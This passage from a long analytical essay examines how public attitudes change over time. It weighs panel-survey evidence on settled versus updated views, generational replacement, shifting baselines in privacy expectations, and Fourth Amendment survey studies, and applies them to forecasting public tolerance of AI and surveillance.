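where φ is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people only fluctuate around a baseline, and it rises towards 1 if changes last. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one at all, and is zero if people answer at random.

The constant α absorbs any change that affects everyone equally. If a scandal permanently made every respondent two points less tolerant of cameras, φ would still be 0.5. So the method detects people who change position relative to others, but it can miss a lasting period effect. Mistakes in answering look like temporary changes, which pulls φ towards 0.5.

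### Stable views and their exceptions

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which re-interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each group answered three times over four years. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of updating for 75 of them.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of those people (129) should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 additional people are less than 1 percent of the sample, and φ was higher for this question than for three-quarters of the others.

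Nobody can say which 18 of the 147 had really changed. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) used simulations to estimate from the answers in a panel how many people might have changed, and by how much. They urge researchers to consider carefully when such data support claims about individuals.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) retested the same questions by measuring how well each model fitted all three answers, rather than just the last. They analysed each group's answers to each question separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of cases and the active updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. A model in which neither individuals' baselines nor the average answer changed over the four years fitted 83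 percent of cases acceptably, so large shifts hidden in α were probably uncommon.

The exceptions are more relevant to AI. A question about confidence in the leaders of the federal government's executive branch had the highest φ. It was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell before and after Barack Obama became president, so the same wording referred to a different administration in the second interview. All six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when prominent politicians were publicly revising their positions.

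AI resembles these exceptions because the systems that people call "AI" changed greatly between surveys and the news covered them heavily. Most of the 183 questions were about long-familiar subjects such as religion, race, public spending and free speech. The finding that people rarely change their minds about those subjects is weak evidence that they will rarely change their minds about AI.

### Small changes over longer periods

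Four years may be too short to see people change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years and a model in which each person's answers could follow their own upward or downward line. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that this model fitted best for 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

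Gnambs and Appel found a fall in Europeans' comfort with robots at work that was more than four times as large and took half the time. Their surveys questioned different people each time, so the comparison is rough, but opinion on robots at work seems to have been less stable than opinion on most subjects in long panels.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much people change rather than whether they change at all. They examined 609 questions from seven panels in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. For each question they set aside the part of the variation that looked like noise, and calculated

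ω = C / (C + D)

where C is the variation due to people changing during the study and D is the variation due to stable differences between them. The median ω was 0.09 and the highest was 0.26. The questions with the most change were typically about particular leaders or parties, life satisfaction, or the respondent's finances.

D includes the effects of everything that happened to people before their first interview. For someone first interviewed at 60, that includes four decades of adult life, so a low ω does not show that people's views were fixed in childhood.

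People with less education changed their answers more. On more than 80 percent of questions in the American data, change during the study accounted for a larger share of the variation among people without a college degree than among those with one. The Swiss surveys on automated decisions found a similar difference between education groups on AI diagnosis.

In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) concludes that most cultural change today comes from cohort replacement, but that prominent public issues can be exceptions. Vaisey attributes about 85 percent of the change in American attitudes to interracial marriage to replacement. Fosse and Winship criticise the assumptions of the kind of hierarchical model used to estimate this figure, so the exact share is uncertain.

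Research on marijuana legalisation shows how easily too much can be credited to cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on the issue and inferred that replacement had driven the recent change in opinion. But Baby Boomers had also become more favourable, and φ cannot detect a shift that nearly everyone shares. Vaisey and Kiley's retest did find lasting individual change on marijuana in at least one of the three groups.

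### Whether young adults change more

Krosnick and Alwin tested the impressionable years hypothesis on panels of American voters interviewed between 1956 and 1980. Their results supported it over the rival hypothesis that people gradually become less open to change.

Kiley and Vaisey's results are more mixed. Of the 108 questions with some evidence of updating, 86 showed no consistent difference by age. Younger people made more lasting changes on 14, and older people did on the other eight. One of those eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not consider until their own parents grow old.

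The 14 questions on which the young changed more don't all fit the hypothesis either. On some, such as whether most people can be trusted, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30, as the hypothesis predicts. On others, such as government spending on health care, older people also made lasting changes, though fewer, which better fits a gradual decline in openness.

The survey interviewed nobody under 18, so it could not detect whether views had settled before then. Kiley and Vaisey suspect that many views on race, gender and family had, since respondents did not update them at any adult age. If attitudes to cameras form the same way, the cameras in a child's home and school could shape them more than those a person encounters at 22.

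A Dutch panel gives the hypothesis more direct support. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* used interviews from 2008 to 2025 to compare people's views before and after they lost a job. Unemployment increased support for redistribution among young adults but not among older people. Losing a job to automation might have a similar effect on a young person's view of AI, although the study did not test that.

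An event can also change a cohort's views without making its members agree. Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, examined how non-Hispanic white Americans' opinions of the police changed after a police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis in May 2020. Younger people's opinions became strongly unfavourable, whereas older people's changed less and tended to return to what they had been. Nearly all of the difference between younger and older people came from young Democrats and independents, which left the younger cohort divided by party.

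Keskintürk argues that young people know fewer arguments about an issue, so they have little to weigh against a new one from their own political side. On a long-debated subject such as policing, that makes the young easier to influence than the old. But in 2022 most 60-year-olds had as little experience of chatbots as most 20-year-olds. If prior knowledge is what protects people from influence, older people should be less protected on AI than on policing. The fall in concern that Pew found among Americans aged 50 to 64 is consistent with this.

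The panels therefore support a weak version of the hypothesis, in which young adults are more open to lasting changes in their views on some subjects. They don't justify assuming that everyone over 30 has fixed opinions, especially about a technology that is new to people of all ages.

### Danes before and after ChatGPT

Isaksen and colleagues first surveyed people in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In the 2024 survey, 1,195 of the 5,899 participants (20 percent) said they had tried ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of each group who held each view of AI in health care.

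| View | Tried ChatGPT: 2022 | Tried ChatGPT: 2024 | Had not tried it: 2022 | Had not tried it: 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| Benefits equal risks | 16.9 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Don't know | 18.9 | 17.2 | 42.7 | 45.1 |

Before ChatGPT existed, the people who would later try it were already 26 points more likely than the others to see net benefits in medical AI. The gap was the same in 2024. A survey taken only in that year would have missed the earlier gap, and a reader might have concluded that using AI makes people favour it. The people who tried ChatGPT were also five years younger on average, more often men, and much more likely to have had over 15 years of education (54 percent compared with 35).

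People who choose to use a technology may already differ from those who don't, and this self-selection affects every comparison between the two groups. Isaksen and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing users and non-users who had given the same answer in 2022. Among those who had answered "don't know", 29 percent of users and 14 percent of non-users saw net benefits by 2024. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, users' odds of making this move rather than remaining unsure were 3.2 times those of non-users (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who already had an opinion, users were also less likely than non-users to become unsure.

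The researchers conclude that exposure to ChatGPT reduced uncertainty and softened the general turn towards scepticism. The table supports the first claim, since "don't know" answers fell by about 2 points among users and rose by about 2 among non-users. It gives less support to the second, since the share who saw net benefits fell by 5.8 points in both groups and the share who saw mainly risks rose slightly more among users.

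The settled dispositions model could also explain why some undecided people became favourable. They may have had a usual view, happened to answer "don't know" in 2022, and later returned to that view. Among people who gave a definite answer in 2022, 76 percent of those who later used ChatGPT saw net benefits, compared with 61 percent of those who did not. If 38 percent of the undecided users and 22 percent of the undecided non-users were returning to a usual view, and their views were split in those same proportions, about 29 percent of the undecided users and 13 percent of the undecided non-users would have moved to seeing net benefits. These figures are close to the actual ones, so the shift could have happened without ChatGPT changing anyone's mind.

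The share of such temporary "don't knows" could well have been higher among users. The researchers counted people who had never heard of AI in 2022 as "don't know", and those people had no usual view to return to. A third survey would help distinguish this explanation from a real effect of using ChatGPT.

Younger participants were more likely to switch between opposite views, in both directions. A participant ten years younger than another had about 1.4 times the odds of moving from "benefits outweigh risks" to "risks outweigh benefits", rather than keeping the same view. The odds of the reverse move were about 2.6 times as high, although only 196 people had started out seeing mainly risks. Younger people who had been unsure were also somewhat more likely to move to either view. These results don't show that younger people became more or less accepting overall. The participants' average age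 was 65, so the comparison is mostly between people in late middle age and pensioners.

The sample limits what the survey can show about Danes in general. By design, about half of the participants had diabetes, and all had volunteered for further studies. Only 13 percent of the ChatGPT users used it often. The question was also about benefits and risks, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm in hospitals can still object to it making a diagnosis unchecked.

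### Trust and experience in other panels

People who know little about a technology may judge it by how much they trust the institutions responsible for it. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. Their method separates differences between people from changes within one person. In simplified form,

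attitude to AI = a + b × (person's average trust) + w × (trust now − person's average trust)

The slope b compares people who generally trust institutions with people who generally don't, and w measures whether a person's attitude to AI changes when their own trust does. Koivula and colleagues found that stable differences in trust, especially trust in the European Union, strongly predicted more positive and less negative attitudes to AI.

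That finding is about b, so it does not imply that a government could make people favour AI by winning their trust. People who trust the EU may also be better educated or more optimistic. A large w would be better evidence that changes in trust affect attitudes to AI, although a single event, such as a scandal over a government algorithm, could damage both trust and attitudes to AI at once.

Panels of AI users can show whether people's attitudes change before or after they start using a system. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, questioned an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025, about two months apart. They asked about people's use of generative AI, their knowledge of it and their attitudes to it. Users' favourable views are more likely to come from self-selection if approval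 rises in the months before people first use a chatbot, and from experience if it rises only afterwards. The researchers had finished collecting the data but were still analysing much of it in January 2026.

Experience does not always increase trust. 1KA, a Slovenian survey platform, reports that trust in generative AI was lower than in 2025 among both new and existing users. In its survey, 42 percent of users were concerned about AI's future development and 15 percent were enthusiastic. Trust could have fallen among new users because people who started later were more cautious to begin with. This explains a fall among existing users less well, though some of them may have started only the year before. Surveying the same users each year would rule out this explanation.

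### Facebook profiles from 2005 to 2011

Records of behaviour avoid some problems of surveys because nobody has to remember or describe what they did. In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed the profiles of 5,076 Facebook users from 2005 to 2011. All belonged to Carnegie Mellon University's network on the site, according to Threatpost's *Seven-Year Facebook Study Warns of ‘Silent Listeners’*, so the results may not apply to people who joined Facebook later or had less education.

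For several years these users showed less and less personal information to strangers on the network. Near the end of the period, changes by Facebook stopped this decline and partly reversed it. Meanwhile, users showed more to their Facebook friends, which also gave more information to what Stutzman and colleagues call "silent listeners", meaning Facebook itself, outside apps and, indirectly, advertisers.

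The early decline fits Andreas Kluth's view that young people would grow out of over-sharing. Most of the experts Pew canvassed did not expect this. But like any panel, the record alone can't show how much of the change came from people getting older and how much came from the period they were living through.

Changes in what people disclose reflect changes in their preferences only if the choices on offer stay the same. They did for Goldfarb and Tucker's income question, but Facebook changed its settings. An analyst who looked only at the last years of the Facebook record might have mistaken the effect of those changes for users' growing comfort with publicity.

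The answer also depends on who receives the information. Someone who starts hiding their birthday from strangers but posts more photographs for friends shares less with the public and more with Facebook. This person seems to care more about privacy than before if a study measures public disclosure, but less if it measures the data Facebook holds.

Carnegie Mellon University said that users in the study had sometimes increased their disclosures to other parties without knowing it, and people can't accept a practice they don't know about. Acquisti added that "the network keeps changing, affecting their decisions".

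A better test of preference would be what people do after a company makes their information more public by default. Restoring the old setting shows that they object, but people who keep the new one may approve of it, may not have noticed the change, or may have given up looking for a way to undo it.

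## Does living with a practice change what people expect?

After Facebook made a default setting more public, users who kept the new setting may have forgotten the old one, and people who joined later never saw it. Both groups could come to regard the new setting as normal without deciding that it was acceptable. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. People's idea of what is normal changes, so they fail to notice a gradual loss.

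The idea comes from fisheries science. In 1995 the marine scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later declines from that level. If stocks fell by 30 percent during each of five successive careers, each generation would see a 30 percent loss, but only about 17 percent of the original stock would be left.

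The conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of the problem in 2009. In generational amnesia, young people never knew the earlier state, and older people don't tell them about it. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the earlier state forget it.

Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted. The world must actually have changed, and people's perceptions must differ by age or experience in a way that matches the change. If sparrows have become rarer, for example, older people should remember more sparrows than younger people do. Researchers would need records of sparrow numbers to tell whether those memories were accurate or nostalgic.

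Personal amnesia is harder to detect this way, because it removes the age difference. Suppose that data collection grows by g units a year. People who judge it against the level when they were 20 perceive

growth = g × (age − 20),

which is 40g for a 60-year-old and nothing for a 20-year-old. If people of every age instead judge it against the level L years ago, they all perceive

growth = g × L.

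With personal amnesia, people forget earlier conditions they lived through, so young and old agree on how much data collection has grown. If it grows at a steady pace, the growth they perceive stays the same however much data companies end up collecting. A survey that finds no age gap is therefore evidence against generational amnesia, but it doesn't rule out personal amnesia. To detect that, researchers have to compare people's memories with records from the time.

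Even in conservation, the evidence for shifting baselines is thin. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found evidence of them in the British public's perceptions of birds, but noted that there was little other empirical evidence. Pauly's argument was about professionals. Researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, and found no significant effect of experience on their beliefs about how common six species were, had been at their peak, or ought to be. Perhaps people who can look up old bird counts rely less on memory.

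### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many years of past weather people use to judge what is normal. The researchers took 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that county and time of year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, they could check whether people commented less on an unusual temperature after several years of similar temperatures.

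People commented more about the weather when a cold time of year was even colder than usual, but after about five years of similar cold the extra comments had disappeared. The extra comments about unusually hot and humid weeks disappeared sooner, although that estimate is less precise. The results are consistent with people comparing the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years mattering most.

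Generational amnesia can't explain a change this fast, because younger people replace older ones too slowly. Most of the change must have come from people revising their own idea of normal weather.

Moore and colleagues also checked whether people had stopped minding the extreme temperatures, not just remarking on them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found it was more negative during the same hot and cold spells. That effect showed no sign of fading, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure.

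The five-year figure may not apply to surveillance. Everyone feels the temperature, but much data collection is invisible, and people can't get used to something they have never noticed. The difference between remarking on something and minding it is more likely to apply. If people complain less about cameras than they once did, they may have come to accept them or may just have stopped mentioning them.

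A six-week experiment suggests that discomfort can return when people are reminded of surveillance. Researchers randomly showed 827 people accounts of how organisations track them online. This made participants less comfortable sharing opinions and searching for information online, although most had presumably lived with such tracking for years.

### Shifting baselines and online privacy

*How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, applies Pauly's idea of shifting baselines to internet surveillance. Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, and some people in the security community concluded that the company was spying on its users. Others objected to the word "spying", arguing that everyone expects cloud providers to monitor their customers. Schneier and Raghavan see this objection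 as an example of a shifted baseline. People used to run standalone software on computers they controlled, but most apps now send information back to the company that made them. According to the essay, each generation gets used to the level of privacy it had in its youth.

The claim easily meets Papworth's first condition. The essay doesn't measure the growth of data collection, but few people would dispute it. For the second condition, the essay would need evidence that people of different ages have different ideas of how much privacy is normal, but it offers none and relies instead on the analogy with fish.

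Other evidence gives the idea only limited support. Younger Americans were more willing than older ones to state their income online, as generational amnesia would predict, but Goldfarb and Tucker found that refusals rose at every age as online data collection grew. Not everyone assumes that companies share their data, either. Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users in 2015 for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* and found that 65 percent did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. About half wrongly believed that a supermarket needs a customer's permission to sell information about their food purchases.

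The essay, by contrast, claims that everyone, including ordinary users, "expects that what you do with modern tech isn't private". But many Americans in 2015 expected more privacy protection than they had. Their expectations may have fallen since the days of standalone software, but they had not fallen as far as their actual privacy.

This question is difficult partly because "expect" can mean either to predict something or to feel entitled to it. A customer can predict that Microsoft will monitor its service and still feel entitled to privacy. Living with a practice teaches people to predict it, but this would amount to growing acceptance only if it also made them feel less entitled to object.

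Researchers could test the essay's claim directly by asking people of different ages how much a typical company could learn about its customers in 2005, then comparing the answers with records of what companies collected at the time. If people who were adults in 2005 remembered less data collection than younger people imagined, and the records matched their memories, that would be evidence of generational amnesia. If the older people also overestimated data collection, they would have forgotten how private life used to be.

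### The circular test in American law

The two meanings of "expect" matter in American courts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and judges must often decide whether a police action counts as a search. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) explains that most courts use a test from the 1967 Supreme Court case *Katz v. United States*. Under this test, a police action is a search if the person showed an actual expectation of privacy and society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

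Critics call this test circular. Scott-Hayward and colleagues cite an example from the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, in which the government announces that it will monitor all telephone conversations. Under the test, nobody could then reasonably expect a call to be private, so the Constitution would no longer protect calls. In 1979 the Supreme Court imagined a similar case, in which the government announced on national television that officials could now enter any home without a warrant. It thought that judges would then have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

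The criticism has practical force only if people's expectations follow official rules and practice. Surveys can test this, but Scott-Hayward and colleagues found that few courts have been willing to use such research.

*Riley v. California* gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to compare what people expected before and after a change in the law. On 25 June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Federal appeals courts had frequently allowed such searches without one, and the ruling surprised many lawyers and made the front pages. Researchers had guessed roughly when it would come, so they surveyed a sample of American adults two weeks before it and further samples one week, one year and two years after it.

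Respondents imagined that the police had arrested someone. They considered eight searches of the person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in the person's car. They rated whether the person would reasonably expect each search, and the researchers converted these ratings into a privacy score from 1 to 5. Respondents also judged whether the police would need a warrant.

| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
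|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Expected privacy of phones (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Respondents who had heard of the ruling | – | 40% | 21% | 22% |

Expectations of privacy for phones rose slightly in the week after the ruling, but the increase had vanished a year later. The increase came only from people who had heard of the ruling. Their average privacy score that week was 3.19, compared with 2.88 among people who had not heard of it, whose answers did not differ significantly from those given before the ruling. Expectations about physical searches hardly changed, so the public had not become more protective of privacy in general.

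The researchers concluded that circularity is a myth, at least in the medium term. The surveys show that one prominent ruling had no lasting effect on what people expected, but they are much weaker evidence about decades of gradual change.

The ruling expanded privacy, while critics of the *Katz* test mainly worry about people getting used to having less of it. Expectations of privacy also had limited room to rise, since respondents already thought that two-thirds of the phone searches required a warrant. The ruling announced a new practice, but few people ever experience a police search of their phone, so the public had little chance to get used to it. Finally, two years is too short for generational amnesia to have much effect.

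Some results from the same surveys also fit a gradual loss of privacy expectations. Respondents rated whether eight other police practices would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, on the same 1-to-5 scale, and three of the ratings fell. Between 2014 and 2016, the rating for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam dropped from 4.03 to 3.75, and the rating for using facial recognition at a public sporting event dropped from 2.67 to 2.47. The rating for obtaining someone's emails from their internet provider dropped from 3.26 just after the ruling to 3.07 two years later.

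The rating for webcams fell by slightly more than *Riley* had briefly raised the rating for phones. The researchers rightly did not attribute the declines to *Riley*, which had favored privacy. The attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015 can't fully explain them either, because the ratings for webcams and emails were already lower in the survey that finished in early June that year. The other five ratings, including those for a camera in a public park and for tracking a car by GPS, did not change significantly. Modest declines in three of eight ratings over two years are not enough to establish a trend.

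### Police intrusions thirty years apart

A comparison over a longer period suggests the opposite. In 1993 the legal scholars Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher published people's ratings of how intrusive various police methods were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Jacobi and Jaeger repeated 15 of the 1993 scenarios with 118 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and presented the results to other law professors in *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024). The table shows seven of these scenarios.

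| What the police do | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question someone on a public sidewalk for ten minutes | 70 | 46 |
| Follow a pedestrian in a police car | 33 | 59 |
| Stop drivers at a roadblock to look at the occupants | 37 | 60 |
| Go through rubbish in opaque bags | 45 | 58 |
| Obtain a person's voiceprint | 48 | 71 |
| Look through bank records | 72 | 86 |
| Search a person's bedroom | 85 | 87 |

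The average intrusiveness rating across all 15 scenarios rose from 59 to 69. Every statistically significant change was an increase, except for questioning on the sidewalk. The ratings did not correlate significantly with Supreme Court rulings. For example, courts had long allowed the police to examine bank records, yet people rated this almost as intrusive as a search of their bedroom.

If living with a police practice wore down people's objections, some sign of it should have appeared within 30 years, and the exception may be one. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that people may have become used to police stops, or that *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 ruling that allows brief stops on reasonable suspicion, may have influenced them. The ruling alone is an unconvincing explanation, because people still rated such questioning as highly intrusive 25 years after it. The spread of stop-and-frisk policing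 and the publicity around it fit the timing better.

One weakness of the comparison is that the 118 paid online respondents may simply use higher numbers than the 1993 participants did, which would make nearly everything look more intrusive than before. This would affect the order of the scenarios less, and the order changed little, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of ratings. However, questioning on the sidewalk fell from fifth place to fourteenth. The safest conclusion is that people's objections mostly kept their relative strength, but one clearly weakened.

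Jacobi and Jaeger also asked about five newer methods, such as smart glasses that identify people by their faces and a camera drone above someone's back yard. These averaged about 75, compared with 69 for the older methods. They may have seemed worse because they were unfamiliar, in which case the ratings should fall as people get used to them. But the methods also differ in what the police learn. One of the five was hiding a listening device on someone's desk, which people would probably dislike however familiar it became.

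### What other people are thought to expect

In the second part of the study, the same 118 people rated eight scenarios in which the police obtained information stored by a new technology. The scale ran from "clearly no expectation of privacy" to "clear expectation of privacy". Before each rating, participants read what share of other people believed that an expectation of privacy was reasonable. The share was 23, 51, 74 or 89 percent, and some participants saw a phrase such as "a significant minority" instead of the number.

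People who read that a majority expected privacy gave significantly higher ratings than those who read that a minority did. The size of the majority made no detectable difference, even between 51 and 89 percent. Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) conclude in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, the published version of the work, that beliefs about others' views strongly affect what people consider reasonable, while legal precedent and government action have little effect.

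This does not necessarily conflict with the stable answers in the *Riley* surveys, because the two studies measured influence at different times. Jacobi and Jaeger recorded people's judgements immediately after giving them the information. At the end of the *Riley* surveys, the researchers also told respondents what the Court had decided, then repeated the questions about phones. Among people who had not known of the ruling, the average privacy score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. That was four times the increase among the public in the week after the ruling.

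It can therefore be easy to change people's answers for a few minutes even when a change that lasts a year is hard to produce. Outside a survey, many people never hear about a ruling and others forget it. Some participants may also have repeated what they had just read because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

The kind of information people receive matters too. Whether society regards an expectation of privacy as reasonable depends partly on what other people think. Someone who learns that only 23 percent of people expect privacy may conclude that society doesn't recognise the expectation and lower their rating, while still objecting just as much to a search of their own data.

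Jacobi and Jaeger's result suggests how expectations could change gradually without any ruling. People rarely see what percentage of others hold a view, but they can see whether others object. If hardly anyone complains about a new camera at work, employees may infer that most of their colleagues don't mind it, and conclude that objecting would be unreasonable. They see this evidence every day, unlike a news story. Neither study tested whether expectations fall in this way.

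### Giving up without approving

It would often be wrong to infer approval from silence, because people who are resigned to a practice don't complain either. Marketers often argue that people give up their data as a fair trade for discounts and services. Turow and colleagues tested this by asking people about such trades in several ways.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Agreed with all three statements describing data exchanges as fair or acceptable | 4% |
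| Accepted such exchanges, judging by their average answer to the three statements | 21% |
| Would let their supermarket collect data on their grocery purchases in return for discounts | 43% |
| Did not want to lose control over their information, but believed they already had | More than 50% |

Twice as many people appeared to accept data collection when the question offered a particular deal as when it asked about fairness. Over two-fifths said they would take the supermarket discount, but a company that read this as approval could have been misled. Of those who would take the discount, 40 percent disagreed that it was okay for a store to use their information to build a picture of them and improve its services, which is a similar exchange.

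Responses also depended heavily on the details of the three statements. Some 91 percent disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Disagreement was 71 percent for the statement about a store that monitored what people did online in exchange for free Wi-Fi, and 55 percent for the one about the store that used information to improve its services.

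Turow and colleagues argue that people give up their data more often out of resignation than because they have weighed the benefits and drawbacks. Their evidence is that 57 percent of those who would take the supermarket's discount were resigned, while only 32 percent generally accepted such exchanges. But they found no statistical relationship between being resigned and taking the discount. The 57 percent mainly reflects how common resignation was among all respondents, more than half of whom were resigned.

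However, people who believed that such exchanges were fair were much more likely to take the discount. Of the 43 percent of the sample who would take it, 32 percent held this belief, or about 14 percent of the whole sample (0.32 × 43). Since 21 percent of the sample held the belief, roughly two-thirds of them would take the discount, compared with 37 percent of everyone else (29 out of 79). But so few people held it that most of those who would take the discount did not approve of such exchanges in general.

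The survey therefore gives good evidence that taking a deal is a poor measure of approval, but it doesn't establish that people took the deal *because* they felt powerless. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) offers another explanation, based on an online field experiment. It argues that people who are concerned about privacy are still willing to disclose information because they are uncertain about the risks. A shopper can see the discount but can't tell whether a record of their groceries will ever harm them, so they have little reason to turn it down.

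Those who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned, and better-informed people were also more likely to take the discount. People who learn more may conclude that there is little they can do, which complicates the suggestion by Hoofnagle and colleagues that ignorance of the law makes young people careless.

Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, regard resignation as a rational response to corporate surveillance and argue that routine business practices encourage it. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, extend the idea from individuals to institutions and describe how shared feelings lead people to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable. Both accounts are mainly theoretical. Researchers could test them by giving people a simple setting that actually stops the collection. Resigned people should use it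 once they believe it works, whereas people who approve of the collection should not.

Surveys can more easily distinguish people who approve of data collection from people who are resigned to it by asking several questions. They could ask whether companies should be allowed to collect the data, whether respondents would stop the collection if it took a single click, and whether they think they can stop it now. Fewer people would want to stop the collection if approval were growing. If resignation were growing, many would still want to stop it, but fewer would think they could.

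Comparing the answers by age would also help to test for generational amnesia. People can only be resigned to losing control if they still want it. If people who grew up with constant data collection didn't want control, while older people wanted it but had given up, the young would have a different baseline. If both groups wanted control equally and felt equally unable to get it, their similar behaviour would reflect a shared lack of power. Asking respondents what they think most other people want would show whether they were mistaking one another's resignation for approval.

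## How fast tolerance of AI autonomy could change

In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published a way of estimating how much of a change in public opinion comes from people changing their minds and how much from cohort replacement:

total change = change within cohorts + cohort replacement

Kranjac and Wagmiller explain in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (2021) how to calculate the change within cohorts and the contribution of cohort replacement. An analyst fits a line relating opinion to survey year and birth year. The slope for survey year, multiplied by the number of years elapsed, gives the change within cohorts. The slope for birth year, multiplied by the rise in the population's average birth year, gives the contribution of replacement.

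A forecaster can approximate the second part from a single survey:

yearly replacement ≈ share of adults who are new each year × (opinion among newcomers − opinion among those who die)

About 4.3 million Americans now turn 18 each year, roughly 1.6 percent of the country's approximately 270 million adults. If the whole 23-point gap in the Cato Institute poll on household cameras is a cohort effect, support would rise by about 0.4 points a year (0.016 × 23), much as in the simplified country, and reach about 18 percent after a decade.

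Even this is slightly too fast, because only about 3 million adults (1.1 percent) die each year. Counting newcomers and deaths separately, and comparing each group with the average of 14 percent, gives

0.016 × (29 − 14) + 0.011 × (14 − 6) ≈ 0.33 points a year,

or about 17 percent support after a decade. Adult immigrants also join the population, and the calculation leaves them out. American births peaked in 2007, so the number of people turning 18 each year will soon shrink.

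The formula also implies that generational replacement alone can raise acceptance of a practice by at most about 1.6 percentage points a year. That would happen only if every new adult accepted the practice and everyone who died had rejected it.

### What today's age gaps imply

Real age gaps are much smaller than 100 points, and not all of them would increase tolerance. The table applies the 1.6 percent rate to five of these gaps, using the oldest group in each poll to represent people who die. The last row comes from Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), which asked Americans how likely they would be to try a driverless taxi service such as Waymo.

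| Opinion | Youngest group (%) | Oldest group (%) | Effect of replacement (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour government cameras in every household, 2023 | 29 | 6 | +0.4 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2022 | 29 | 45 | −0.3 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 | 55 | 59 | −0.1 |
| Expect AI to affect society negatively, 2026 | 48 | 35 | +0.2 |
| "Not likely at all" to try a self-driving taxi, 2025 | 13 | 51 | −0.6 |

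The Pew series that McClain and Park report shows a 14-point rise in concern about AI in about eight months. An analyst using the 2022 age gap would have predicted a slow decline through generational replacement. At the pace of the camera example, replacement would need nearly 40 years to produce a change as large as 14 points. The age gap in concern also shrank from 16 points to 4 in under four years, so by 2026 replacement had lost most of its effect. A long-range forecast based on an age gap assumes that the gap will last for decades.

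Firebaugh's method doesn't solve the identification problem either, as Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge. In terms of the age, period and cohort slopes used earlier, the survey-year slope is a + p and the birth-year slope is c − a. If the camera gap is purely an age effect, the formula will still show replacement raising support and an equal fall within cohorts cancelling out the rise.

### Same-sex relationships and marriage

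American opinion on same-sex relationships shows how the two parts can combine over several decades. Kranjac and Wagmiller used a General Social Survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with yearly averages in brackets.

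| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 (−0.3 a year) | +4.8 (+0.3 a year) |
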